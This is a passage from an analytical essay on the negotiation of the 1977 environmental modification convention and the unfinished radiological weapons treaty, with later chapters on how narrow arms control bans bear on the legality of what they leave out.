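Mexico's version is stronger because it adds an entitlement. A speed limit of 50 does not entitle a driver to go through a red light at 40, because other rules also apply. Similarly, an act that the convention does not ban may still be illegal under the United Nations Charter, which forbids most uses of force between states, or under the laws of war, which forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the weapon. If a country made a small hostile storm in peacetime and its neighbour called this an illegal use of force, then under the actual text the country could say only that it had not broken the environmental convention, which would not answer the complaint. Under Mexico's text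 it could claim an express treaty right, so the two versions differ in meaning.

The equivalence would be closer to true if no other rule applied to small attacks and states were free to do whatever no rule forbids. The second condition raises a larger question about how international law treats silence in a treaty, but Mexico had a reason to think the first mattered here. Marín Bosch described the subject as "totally virgin". A narrow treaty leaves in place any older law that deals specifically with a weapon, but if there is none, military lawyers may well treat the first treaty's threshold as the only limit. This is a good argument about how people would come to use the convention, though it does not show that the two sentences have the same legal meaning.

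The rest of the text supports both sides. Article III states that the convention "shall not hinder" peaceful uses, so the drafters knew how to protect an activity, and they wrote no such protection for small hostile attacks. But they also did not write that other rules of international law still govern those attacks. The Biological Weapons Convention has a clause of that kind, which preserves the Geneva Protocol, and Article III itself refers to international law on peaceful uses. One more sentence about hostile uses would have answered most of the Mexican objection and required the superpowers to give up very little.

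At the committee's last meeting of the year, the American delegation responded to what it called an apparent misconception. It said the treaty was "not permissive" towards hostile use of environmental techniques to produce any of the listed phenomena, because everyone would assume such a use was meant to exceed the threshold. Marín Bosch had a good reply in December. He said that if the superpowers wanted a complete prohibition, he failed to see why they refused to delete the limiting phrase.

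If the phrase leaves any hostile acts outside the ban, the American assurance is incomplete; otherwise, the phrase is unnecessary. The Americans could have answered that it served only to keep minor quarrels out of the treaty's complaints procedure. But a state that wanted this could have put the threshold in the article on complaints and made the prohibition itself complete.

### Replies to the objection

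Argentina had already warned that the phrase could legitimise attacks below the threshold. The main American argument was that a ban without a threshold would cause friction over trivial issues and lead to accusations that nobody could prove, and India agreed about the trivial disputes. Argentina replied that such disputes should be no more common than under the biological convention, which has no threshold, and that consultation between the parties could settle them. It added that the words "as the means of destruction, damage or injury" already kept harmless activities out of the ban.

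Argentina was right about trivial disputes. Ordinary cloud seeding for farmers is not a hostile act, and a government could reject a complaint about it without considering how many square kilometres it affected. The American point about proof is harder to dismiss, because an artificial storm looks much like a natural one, whereas a laboratory can identify a germ. A country could blame every dry spring on a neighbour's weather programme. But the threshold does not solve this problem, because a large flood would be just as hard to trace to an enemy as a small one, and a mistake would have worse political consequences.

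Brazil's support was more qualified than its vote suggests. It said it had been ready from the beginning to accept the superpowers' draft, but by the end of the session it shared other delegations' concern about Article I. It also entered a formal reservation about the agreed meanings, which it considered "definitely not satisfactory". It still wanted the convention, as it had wanted the Biological Weapons Convention, although it deplored the neglect of more central issues.

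The Netherlands had preferred a total ban. A Dutch delegate later looked for hostile acts that the text would still permit, and found little beyond making fog and diverting a creek. This is a useful reply to Mexico because it tests the objection against actual cases. Still, fog was one of the two methods the Defense Department had wanted to keep. The other was rain-making, and the text rules out a small artificial storm only if it counts as a change in weather patterns.

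The creek is not trivial either. In the General Assembly, the Bolivian delegate, Gutiérrez, recalled that rebels besieging La Paz in colonial times had cut off the city's water by diverting the river Choqueyapu. He told the story in support of the convention, arguing that the ban would cover such a hostile diversion because a region's ecological balance included its water, as Pakistan had also said. Under the agreed meaning of "severe", he was probably right whenever people depended on the stream.

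Romania raised a different objection, telling the Geneva committee that the drafts reflected the views of states with large territories and a uniquely high level of technology, and needed adapting for smaller countries. The area threshold for "widespread" damage, several hundred square kilometres, is a tiny part of the Soviet Union but the whole of Grenada, which voted against the convention. The severity test protects a small country from the worst attacks, but the area test protects it much less, because an attack could affect most of the country without being clearly widespread.

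### What the critics changed

The committee set up a working group on the convention, as Mexico had suggested, and it met 29 times between 2 July and 1 September 1976. The delegations that wanted changes obtained several:

- Parties can call a committee of experts to establish the facts of a dispute before anyone goes to the Security Council. The identical drafts had provided only for consultation and then a complaint to the Council.
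- A review conference must meet five years after the convention enters into force and examine whether Article I is working. About a dozen delegations had asked for such conferences.
- Article III contains a promise to exchange information and cooperate on peaceful uses, which Argentina and Egypt had wanted.
- The preamble refers to eliminating the dangers of environmental warfare, at the suggestion of Argentina, Iran and Mongolia. The first version spoke of limiting them.
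- The three adjectives have agreed meanings, and the list of phenomena moved from Article II to an understanding, with a statement that it is not exhaustive. Sweden and the Netherlands had feared that readers would take the list as complete.
- The Secretary-General of the United Nations is the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records and convenes its meetings, as Australia had proposed.

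The superpowers refused to remove the threshold, protect states outside the treaty, or add a ban on threats or preparation for use. The result resembled that of the seabed talks, where the other delegations improved the procedures but could not widen the main prohibition. According to Marín Bosch, one superpower said from the outset that the text of Article I was not negotiable, and the other supported it despite having first proposed a total ban.

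Mexico called the changes cosmetic, but welcomed the new complaints article as an appreciable step forward. The expert committee is an improvement on the biological convention because no permanent member of the Security Council can veto it. The depositary must convene it within a month of a request, and every party may appoint an expert. However, the experts cannot vote on matters of substance. They can only send the parties a summary that includes everybody's views, so an accused state can add its own version of events. Italy doubted that the experts' work would have any practical effect on the Security Council. Only the Council can order an investigation, and the accused state may have a veto there or an ally with one.

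Some delegations also worried about the status of the agreed definitions. West Germany wanted them in the convention itself, while Brazil wanted them only in the committee's report. Pakistan said it would accept the threshold if the definitions were precise and realistic, but complained that the committee had relegated them to an understanding of unclear legal force. The definitions went only into the report, as Brazil wanted, so the treaty itself states the threshold without numbers.

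### The votes of December 1976

The General Assembly's First Committee had two resolutions to choose from. Finland introduced one that supported the convention, and the two superpowers were among its sponsors. Argentina, Mexico, Panama and Peru submitted the other, which originally asked the Geneva committee to continue negotiating for another year. They later revised it to ask only that governments study the text and send their views by 30 June 1977.

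Several governments defended an imperfect text. East Germany warned that the slogan "All or nothing" would not produce disarmament, and that delay would help the states already able to develop these techniques (UN General Assembly, *Verbatim Record of the 25th Meeting*, 1976). Jordan's delegate argued that in such a new field only trial and error could reveal the loopholes, and noted that the parties could amend the convention later (UN General Assembly, *Verbatim Record of the 42nd Meeting*, 1976). Bangladesh welcomed the text but worried that nobody could distinguish peaceful techniques from military ones (UN General Assembly, *Verbatim Record of the 39th Meeting*, 1976).

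Nigeria persuaded the sponsors of the Finnish text to soften it, so that the Assembly would "refer" the convention to governments for their consideration, where the first version had "commended" it. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (1976) describes the votes of 3 December. India, supported by Nigeria, asked the committee to vote on the Finnish text first, and won 59 to 31, with 30 abstentions. The text then passed 89 to 11, with 25 abstentions. Finland and India next proposed to take no action on Mexico's resolution, and this passed by only 49 to 42, with 35 abstentions. A week later the full Assembly approved the convention 96 to 8, with 30 abstentions.

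Marín Bosch complained of irregular manoeuvres and an intense campaign by the superpowers. He also claimed that at least 43 of the delegations that voted for the convention had been prepared to vote on Mexico's resolution as well. The roll calls confirm the number, but only 16 of the 43, including Romania, Algeria and Spain, had voted against setting Mexico's resolution aside. The other 27, including Sweden and Yugoslavia, had abstained, which could mean that a government had no instructions or did not want to offend either side.

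Even so, the superpowers won the last vote in the First Committee by just seven votes. That narrow margin is a better guide to governments' unease than the large majority for the convention. But the revised Mexican resolution asked for more time and did not mention the threshold, so a government could have supported it simply because it had received the final text only three months earlier. The superpowers also had real support outside their own alliances, since India, a leading nonaligned state, proposed both of the procedural motions.

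Burundi, Mauritius, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago voted against the convention in the First Committee but abstained in the full Assembly within a week. Peru had been one of the original sponsors of the rival resolution.

### Time taken from the test ban

Myrdal had left office by 1976, and Inga Thorsson spoke for Sweden. On 8 November she told the First Committee that thirty years of disarmament negotiations had continually diverted attention from the central problems, and gave the convention as an example. It had no disarmament effects, she said, because it banned only the use of techniques that were still largely undeveloped. But she welcomed it as the first draft arms control treaty in several years, and Sweden supported it "with some misgivings", mostly about the Security Council veto.

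China went further. Its delegate, Huang, said the convention was among the Soviet proposals whose only practical purpose was to mislead the public and divert its attention. China has since joined the convention.

The Geneva committee's timetable gives the diversion claim some support. The General Assembly had asked it to give the highest priority to a complete test ban, and had requested a text on environmental warfare in 1976 only "if possible". The committee created a working group to negotiate the environmental text but none to negotiate the test ban. On the test ban, it held meetings with experts and, at Sweden's suggestion, set up a group of seismologists to study how to detect underground explosions. The seismologists met six times that summer, and their instructions explicitly barred them from judging whether a detection system would be good enough to verify a treaty.

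Thorsson's own speech gives reason to doubt that more meetings would have produced a test ban. She said its fate depended on the two leading nuclear powers and that other states could contribute only marginally. If she was right, the delegates who spent 29 meetings on environmental warfare could not have settled the test ban anyway. The stronger complaint is that the new treaty let the superpowers show the Assembly some progress in a year when they had made little elsewhere. Marín Bosch made this complaint, saying that after five years of sterile efforts the co-chairs wanted "results" to present.

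### Herbicides and the wider reading

The convention now has 78 parties, well under half of the world's states. They include the United States, Russia, China, India and Britain. Argentina joined in 1987 despite its early objections, but Mexico has never joined.

Jordan hoped that experience would lead to amendments, but it has not. The parties held review conferences in 1984 and 1992 and left the threshold in place. Jozef Goldblat, a specialist in arms control law, made much the same criticism of the convention as Mexico had. He argued that the ban seemed to miss the limited techniques armies were most likely to use, such as changing the weather over a battlefield, while covering methods that might never be feasible.

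At their second conference, in 1992, the parties confirmed that the convention forbids the hostile use of herbicides as an environmental modification technique if this upsets the ecological balance of a region and so causes widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The American delegation had said essentially the same in Geneva in 1976, when Britain asked about herbicides, so the decision was less of a change than some lawyers suggest. It turned one drafter's answer into a statement by the parties, but it did not lower the threshold.

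Herbicides matter because they do not fit the usual reading of the convention. Most lawyers have read it as banning only attacks that set off a natural process which then does the damage, such as triggering an earthquake to destroy a city. On this reading, setting fire to a forest or poisoning a lake would not count, however much it harmed the environment. Some commentators concluded for this reason that the convention would not have applied when Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991. Iraq had also signed the treaty without ratifying it.

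Other lawyers now argue for a broader reading, in which burning, poisoning or physically moving parts of the landscape can be an environmental modification technique. They point out that the definition covers "any technique" and does not mention advanced science. They also rely on the understanding about Article II, which lists an upset in a region's ecological balance alongside earthquakes and tsunamis. An army can cause such an upset by quite simple means, such as spraying herbicides from an aircraft. They argue that it would be odd if a party broke the convention by causing a volcanic eruption but not by blasting a mountainside to start an equally destructive landslide.

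The negotiating record only partly supports this broad reading. The American answer about herbicides favours it, but the same delegation also explained that Article II concerned the manipulation of natural processes, not the effects of other methods of warfare on the environment. If the broad reading counted every large bombardment as environmental modification, the words "deliberate manipulation of natural processes" would mean nothing. Herbicides can satisfy that phrase because they interfere with plant growth, but it is less clear that bombing an oil well satisfies it.

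Dams are another difficult case. Britain asked in 1976 whether the ban would cover "dam-busting", but neither understanding mentions it. The question became practical in June 2023, when the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine flooded about 600 square kilometres. Ukraine blames Russia, which denies responsibility, and both are parties to the convention. The flood was clearly large enough to count as widespread, which would meet the threshold. A complaint would depend on proving who breached the dam, and on whether releasing a reservoir counts as manipulating a natural process. Although Russia could veto a Security Council investigation, Ukraine could still request the committee of experts, which could collect evidence but not vote on who was responsible.

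## The radiological weapons treaty that was never concluded

In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union presented another joint text in Geneva, to ban radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Two and a half years earlier they had won acceptance for the environmental convention despite complaints that it was too narrow. This time the critics held out for a wider ban, and thirteen years of talks produced neither a narrow treaty nor a wider one. The case is therefore useful for judging what critics gain by refusing a narrow text.

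### What the proposal covered

The new Committee on Disarmament (renamed the Conference on Disarmament in 1984) had about forty members, and the superpowers no longer presided over the discussion of their draft. The US and Soviet delegations submitted "major elements" of a treaty rather than a finished text, but hoped the committee could complete the treaty in time for the General Assembly that autumn.

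Adrian Fisher, again the American delegate, explained the main provisions, according to the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Fortieth Meeting* (1979). Parties would promise not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, possess or use radiological weapons. The definition covered any device "specifically designed" to cause harm by scattering radioactive material, and any material specifically designed for that purpose. Nobody designs spent reactor fuel as a weapon, so another paragraph banned deliberately spreading other radioactive material to cause destruction, damage or injury. Fisher's example was an army that spreads material from spent fuel rods to make an area impassable or force people out.

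Parties would also have had to prevent the loss or diversion of radioactive material that could be used in such a weapon. In a dispute, they could have turned to a consultative committee of experts or complained to the Security Council, much as under the environmental convention.

The definition of radiological weapons excluded nuclear explosives and the radioactive material they produce, so it did not cover the neutron weapon, a nuclear warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation, which the United States was planning at the time. Kucharski, Bidgood and Warnke find in *Negotiating Draft Radiological Weapons Convention* that the two governments cooperated productively on the radiological text even after those plans became public. East Germany welcomed the joint proposal and attacked the neutron weapon in the same speech.

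### A weapon neither side had

Both superpowers worked on radiological weapons in the 1940s and 1950s and then abandoned them, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Death Dust*. Zaleski (2011), in *New Types and Systems of WMD*, points out that the weapons disable soldiers slowly, so the enemy can still retaliate, and that contaminated ground slows the attacker's own advance. In 1970 the old Geneva committee considered the subject and endorsed a Dutch conclusion that radiological warfare seemed to have little practical importance.

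Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a radiological weapons programme to cancel in 1979, so by the test set out at the start, their joint proposal appears to have been empty for both. The way they chose the subject supports this. In 1975 the Soviet Union had proposed banning all new weapons of mass destruction, and it later suggested that these might include infrasound weapons and weapons that affect heredity. Western governments refused to ban weapons that nobody could specify. By 1977 the Soviet list had four entries: radiological weapons, particle beams, infrasound and electromagnetic radiation. Only the entry on radiological weapons led to a joint proposal.

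The Australian delegate, James Plimsoll, thought the lack of existing weapons was an advantage. He told the committee that it is always easier to reach agreement where no vested interest has developed (*Final Record of the Forty-First Meeting*, 1979). He also noted that any country with a developed nuclear industry might acquire some capacity to make radiological weapons. The Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, made the same point about the spread of nuclear technology. The ban could therefore have restricted other countries, as Kissinger had hoped the biological ban would, even though its drafters would have given up nothing.

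This concern had some basis, since a later book, also called *Death Dust*, includes case studies of Britain, Iraq and Egypt. More recently, attention has turned to a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo. In the introduction to *Death Dust*, Potter, Bidgood and colleagues mention the idea of packing such a torpedo with radioactive waste, while the European Leadership Network refers to a warhead in a cobalt shell. The 1979 text would have covered a device that scatters waste, but not a nuclear warhead, even one that turns its own casing into fallout.

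### Objections in the enlarged committee

Australia was also the first to slow the negotiations. East Germany wanted the committee to finish before the end of the year, but Plimsoll said his government could not examine the text properly by then. Its experts had to check, for example, that the treaty would not obstruct the medical use of radiation. He called the committee a trustee for the other members of the United Nations and proposed aiming for 1980 instead. Australia was an ally, and Plimsoll supported the treaty itself but objected to the pace.

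In March 1980 the committee set up a working group. Its members all said they were ready to negotiate, but they disagreed about the treaty's scope, definitions, verification and priority. The objection to its priority had some basis. The committee created four working groups that year, and Zaleski's list includes one on radiological weapons but none on a nuclear test ban. Thorsson (1983), in *Negotiating Arms Limitation Agreements*, accused both superpowers of preferring secret bilateral talks and denying the committee the chance to negotiate its most important subjects. She also accused the Soviet Union of hiding its attitude behind "free-of-cost proposals". That description fits the proposed ban on radiological weapons well, although she did not apply it there.

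Excluding nuclear explosives raised a form of the permission claim, because a treaty that condemned radioactive dust as a weapon of mass destruction but explicitly excluded nuclear bombs might seem to accept them. Some delegations wanted the treaty to include provisions on nuclear disarmament, and others wanted it to cover every weapon that uses radiation.

Issraelyan had tried to answer this objection in advance. He said the Soviet Union favoured a complete ban on nuclear weapons, but this treaty had "a framework of its own". Fisher called nuclear explosives a separate category of weapon and said that controlling them was a priority for his government. The text also left parties' obligations under several other agreements unchanged. This answer was reasonable legally but less convincing politically, because in 1982 the United States decided not to resume the test ban talks.

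Sweden's objection was more practical. In 1980 it proposed that the treaty also cover deliberate damage to nuclear installations that might release radioactive material. A power reactor contains far more of this material than a bomb could carry, so an army could contaminate a region by attacking an enemy's plant. The joint text might have covered an attack intended to spread radiation, but it would not have covered one meant to cut off electricity or destroy a nuclear programme, even if the attacker knew that radiation might escape.

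The following year Sweden proposed a ban on attacks against civilian nuclear installations. In June 1981, Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad, and some delegations thought the attack showed why the proposal mattered. Opponents of the proposal replied that it enlarged the scope of the treaty and could prolong the negotiations. It did prolong them, but armies were more likely to violate a ban on such attacks than the rest of the treaty.

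### Why the talks stalled

In 1982 the working group began discussing radiological weapons and attacks on nuclear facilities separately. Most members still wanted some link between the two. Japan suggested an optional protocol on attacks, and Sweden proposed one treaty with two protocols. By 1983 the group had a consolidated text on radiological weapons, but the delegates working on attacks could not agree which facilities to protect. According to Zaleski, they considered:

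- all nuclear facilities;
- all nuclear facilities in developing countries without nuclear weapons;
- civilian facilities only;
- civilian reactors above a certain power, and other civilian facilities with enough dangerous material;
- all facilities under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

In 1984 Sweden tried to reunite the two subjects under the principle that nobody should use radioactive material for hostile purposes, whether by scattering it from a weapon or by attacking a nuclear plant. Many delegations thought this was the best basis for a treaty. Others warned that combining the subjects could block both. The committee worked on the combined approach until 1986. By then, one of its three subgroups was dealing with peaceful uses, the nuclear arms race and nuclear disarmament. In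 1987 the committee separated the subjects again.

By 1992 the draft radiological weapons treaty was at an advanced stage, but the negotiators had not agreed on its scope and definitions, or on which facilities to protect from attack. They asked the Conference for guidance on how to organise their work, but the Conference never set up their group again.

These talks took place during a severe decline in US–Soviet relations. Vlasic, in *Raison D'État v. Raison De l'Humanité*, wrote in 1983 that confrontation between the major powers had virtually paralysed the Geneva committee, which had not completed a draft convention in three years. Negotiations on a test ban and on chemical weapons were also stuck. The radiological treaty might therefore have failed whatever Sweden had done.

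But the two governments cooperated on the draft from 1979 to 1992, according to Kucharski and colleagues, including the years in the 1980s when relations were worst. The timing also points to the dispute over scope as the obstacle. Relations improved greatly in the second half of the decade, and by 1992 the same Conference had finished the much more demanding Chemical Weapons Convention. But questions that delegates had raised in 1980 were still holding up the radiological text.

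The decline in relations probably contributed indirectly. Kucharski and colleagues say that both governments pursued this treaty partly because it was linked to more ambitious agreements. When those agreements stalled, the drafters had less reason to make concessions, and the nonaligned states had less reason to accept a minor treaty as a first step. The drafters also shared responsibility with their critics for the dispute over scope. They could have ended it by accepting Sweden's proposal, although supporters of a ban on attacks would still have had to agree on which facilities it should protect.

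The drafters' weak interest in the weapon also limited the critics' bargaining power, because a government that gives up nothing by signing a treaty loses little if the treaty fails. Sweden and its supporters were asking for a restriction on real military operations in return for agreeing to a treaty that the superpowers would have liked but could easily do without.

### What refusing the narrow text cost

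The refusal did not lead to a better treaty. The European Leadership Network notes that no multilateral arms control measure applies to radiological weapons, and the Conference has not produced a ban on attacking nuclear plants.

The failure to conclude the narrow ban seems to have done little harm so far. Egypt told the United Nations in 2023 that no state or armed group was known to have used radiological weapons in a military confrontation. Zaleski, a former secretary of the Conference, mentioned one attempt, in November 1995, when Chechen militants left a small quantity of caesium-137 in a Moscow park without dispersing it. He doubted that negotiating about "non-existing weapons" was worthwhile, and pointed out that governments had practically forgotten the seabed and environmental treaties after a few review conferences.

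A less noticed part of the 1979 text, the duty to prevent the loss or diversion of radioactive material, might have been more useful. It would have applied to every party years before governments became worried about terrorists with "dirty bombs". Germany cited that threat when it tried unsuccessfully to revive the subject in 2002. Governments have since narrowed the gap with other measures to secure such material, including an IAEA code of conduct.

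The wider ban is harder to assess, because attacks on nuclear facilities have become a serious problem. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, and each side has since accused the other of endangering it, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link at* (2026). The plant produces no electricity but needs it to cool its nuclear fuel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the plant lost its outside supply and relied on emergency generators for the 28th time since the war began, and that the IAEA was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire for repairs.

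Sweden was right about where the danger lay. But its ban on damaging nuclear installations might not have covered much of what has happened in Ukraine, because the damage often occurs outside the plants, for example to substations or distant power lines. Cook (2026), in *"Nuclear safety" warning as strikes cause Chernobyl power reductions*, reports that grid disturbances had also started emergency generators at Chernobyl that month, after months of Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy system.

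Identifying the attacker is another problem. A drone killed a Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work on 9 November 2026. Russia's state nuclear company blamed Ukraine, but the IAEA did not name an attacker (Katola, 2026, *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*).

When Sweden made its proposal, a 1977 protocol on the laws of war already restricted attacks on nuclear power stations, with exceptions. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol, but several militarily important states have never joined, and it does not cover every kind of nuclear facility. A Swedish treaty could have filled some of these gaps. Depending on which facilities the parties chose to protect and whether the states most likely to attack them joined, it might have protected the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed, or the nuclear sites in Iran, where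 Global Issues' *LIVE* (2026) also reports strikes.

The critics therefore gave up a modest benefit for a chance at a larger one, which they did not get. They would probably have done better to accept the radiological ban with a binding promise to keep negotiating about attacks. Such promises are unreliable, but governments eventually kept the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, and Sweden's supporters had little bargaining power to lose by accepting one.

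### The American proposal of 2023

The United States returned to the subject in 2023 with a resolution that asked for even less than the joint text had. The UN General Assembly's *Radiological weapons* (2023) calls on states not to use these weapons or develop, produce or stockpile devices or materials for them. But the treaty it asks the Conference to negotiate "as an initial step" would ban only their use by states. The resolution does not mention attacks on nuclear facilities.

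Iran proposed amendments to extend the future treaty to development, production and stockpiling, which the 1979 text had covered. The First Committee rejected them by 60 votes to 15, with 78 abstentions, and approved the resolution by 159 to 5, with 13 abstentions. Latvia, for a group of sponsors, said that focusing on use would avoid the complications of a broader negotiation. Canada called this a realistic, incremental approach (United Nations, *First Committee Chair, Concluding Session, Says World without Bedrock Treaties Banning Weapons*).

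Several objections resembled those of 1980. Egypt, which abstained, found it hard to support a ban on using radiological weapons while the nuclear powers rejected any ban on using nuclear ones. It also complained that there was no agreed definition. Mexico voted in favour but wanted a future treaty to take a broad approach, and did not think sending the subject back to a deadlocked Conference was a solution.

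Two countries had changed sides. Sweden had spent the 1980s pushing for a broader treaty, but it now joined its Nordic neighbours in supporting the American text and opposing Iran's amendments. The Soviet Union had helped write the 1979 proposal, but Russia voted against the resolution and accused the United States of trying to impose a contested initiative on the Conference.

The resolution asked for negotiations to begin in 2024. The Conference on Disarmament (2025) reports only informal meetings the following year, in a group that also had to discuss two other subjects. Radiological weapons are on the Conference's agenda again for 2026. The Conference acts only by consensus, so Russia can block even this narrower ban.

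## Whether narrow bans give licence to what they leave out

The radiological text never opened for signature, but the five treaties that did are old enough to compare. The table shows what each drafter gave up by signing, what the treaty left out, what the critics changed and whether the ban has become more useful since.

| Treaty | United States gave up | Soviet Union gave up | Left out | What critics changed | Later value |
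|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space, 1967 | An option the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep | Very little; tests of its partial-orbit weapon continued | Missiles, military satellites, conventional weapons in orbit | The promise to share benefits became binding | Higher, if Russia now wants a nuclear weapon in orbit |
| Non-Proliferation, 1968 | Passing on nuclear weapons | Passing on nuclear weapons | The drafters' own arsenals and tests | Article VI, on disarmament talks | High from the start, because it bound other states |
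| Seabed, 1971 | An option on mobile seabed missiles | Probably less | Submarines, sensors, conventional weapons | Complaints, coastal rights, a duty to negotiate | Higher, if reports of a Russian seabed missile are right |
| Biological, 1972 | Nothing beyond its own renunciation of 1969 | A programme it wanted and secretly kept | Chemical weapons, inspection | Synthetic toxins, a firmer promise on chemical weapons | High once the Soviet programme came to light |
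| Environmental, 1977 | Nothing its Defense Department had asked to keep | Nothing known | Effects below the threshold, research | An expert committee, a review conference, agreed definitions | Little so far |

García Robles and Myrdal were nearly right that the superpowers gave up only what neither wanted. Nobody cancelled a programme, and only the biological convention required one of its drafters to stop something it was doing.

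The last column was much harder to predict, because it depended on how military needs would change. So the critics judged the treaties fairly on the evidence they had, but that evidence was a poor guide to what the bans would be worth fifty years later.

The permission claim is that a narrow ban helps to justify the acts in the "Left out" column. Whether it does depends partly on how lawyers interpret a treaty's silence about them.

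### Silence and the "Lotus" principle

An act outside a narrow ban may still be illegal under other rules. If no rule forbids it, a government can rely on the "Lotus" principle that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit.

The name comes from a French steamer, the Lotus, which collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule allowing the prosecution, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice disagreed. It said that restrictions on the independence of states could not be presumed, and that states' discretion was "only limited in certain cases by prohibitive rules".

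On this principle, any freedom to make small storms for hostile use existed before 1977, so the environmental convention did not create the right that Mexico read into it. But a narrow treaty can still weaken the case against what it leaves out. Before the treaty, an opponent of small artificial storms could argue that the law was unsettled and that custom probably forbade them. The other side can now answer that governments considered the question and chose to ban only the large ones. Lawyers often read a deliberate omission this way, and India feared such a reading when it objected in 1966 to the gap in the Outer Space Treaty. The danger is greatest where a customary rule was plausible but not yet established, because the omission then counts as evidence against it.

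Drafters can guard against this. Since 1899 the laws of war have included the Martens Clause, under which people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases the treaties do not cover. The clause is vague, but it stops a government from arguing that anything the treaties do not ban is allowed.

### The partial nuclear treaties in court

Governments put these arguments to the International Court of Justice in the 1990s, after the UN General Assembly asked it whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) records that some states cited the Lotus judgment and objected to the word "permitted", which they said implied that a state needed authorisation. They wanted the question to say "prohibited" instead. Other states replied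 that remarks from the Lotus case did not fit such different circumstances.

The Court avoided choosing between them. The nuclear powers before it had accepted, or at least not disputed, that humanitarian law restricted what they could do, so it did not matter who had the burden of proof. It did say that no rule makes a weapon's legality depend on specific authorisation, and that states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them.

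Both sides then relied on the same partial treaties. Those who thought nuclear weapons illegal saw the agreements that kept them out of certain regions, or limited their testing and spread, as signs that a complete ban was emerging. Their opponents argued that by accepting five states' possession of nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the other parties had also recognised that those states might use them in some circumstances. They added that the nuclear powers' promises not to use the weapons against certain countries would make no sense if every use was already illegal.

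This second argument is the best evidence for the permission claim in the history of these treaties. It meets the test set out at the start, because governments told a court that a text the superpowers had jointly drafted supported the legality of something it did not ban. It also concerns the treaty Myrdal had attacked most strongly. However, the governments relied on explicit wording rather than silence, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a class of nuclear-weapon states and the promises had stated exceptions. An explicit exemption is more useful to a government than an omission, which is also why Russian officials could misuse the words "protective" and "peaceful" in the biological convention.

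The Court did not fully accept either argument. It found that treaties dealing only with the acquisition, deployment or testing of nuclear weapons could be seen as "foreshadowing a future general prohibition", but did not amount to one. Among these treaties it listed those on outer space and the seabed, which critics had dismissed as empty.

The Court addressed a treaty's silence most clearly when it discussed the 1977 protocol on the laws of war. The conference that wrote the protocol had left nuclear weapons aside. The Court said that this omission supported no legal conclusion about their use, and that the older rules on protecting civilians and avoiding unnecessary suffering still applied to them.

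Some states even cited the environmental convention against nuclear weapons, arguing that a nuclear explosion would have widespread and lasting effects. This was the reverse of what Mexico had feared, because these governments were using a narrow convention to argue against a weapon it did not mention. Other states denied that the convention had anything to do with nuclear war. The Court held that environmental treaties did not take away a state's right of self-defence, but that a state must consider the environment when judging what force is necessary and proportionate.

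The Court also considered the General Assembly's 1961 declaration that using nuclear weapons was illegal, which relied on applying general principles to them. It reasoned that the Assembly could simply have cited a specific customary rule if one had existed. In the same way, campaigning for a new ban can look like an admission that the act is still lawful.

According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. It also read Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a duty to achieve nuclear disarmament, not merely to negotiate. The opinion was advisory, and the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Still, Article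 VI as the Court read it gave the nonaligned states, which had added the clause to a superpower draft, a stronger legal argument than they had in 1968.

### Treaties that ask little and governments that obey them

Political scientists reached a version of the emptiness claim in a different way. By the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, had found that governments obey most treaties even though nobody punishes violations. They attributed most violations to unclear wording, weak administration or social and economic change, and preferred consultation and technical help to sanctions.

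Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that governments may comply because the treaties they sign require very little. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in one that made no cuts, counts about the same number of mistakes, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

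The treaty equivalent of musical difficulty is depth of cooperation, which Downs and his colleagues define as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, emptiness is a matter of degree, and a completely empty treaty has a depth of zero.

A hypothetical example shows why a treaty's depth matters. Two rivals each plan to build 100 missiles and consider a treaty under which both would build fewer. If one side cheats for a year, it gains an advantage over the other. The other side then suspends the treaty, and both lose its benefits until the treaty resumes.

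| Missiles each side gives up | Yearly benefit to each side | Gain from a year of cheating | Years of suspension that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Less than one |
| 20 | 40 | 80 | Two |
| 50 | 100 | 500 | Five |

A treaty that capped each side at 100 missiles would have a perfect compliance record without enforcement, because neither side wanted to build more. A treaty that removed 50 missiles from each side would be worth the most, but it would work only if each government believed the other would respond to cheating by suspending the treaty for five years, despite the harm to itself. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit, so good compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence of how a deep one would fare.

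Downs and colleagues modelled this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and consider cutting them equally. A cut of 5 per cent holds if the penalty for cheating lasts two periods. Even a permanent penalty can support only a cut of about 37 per cent.

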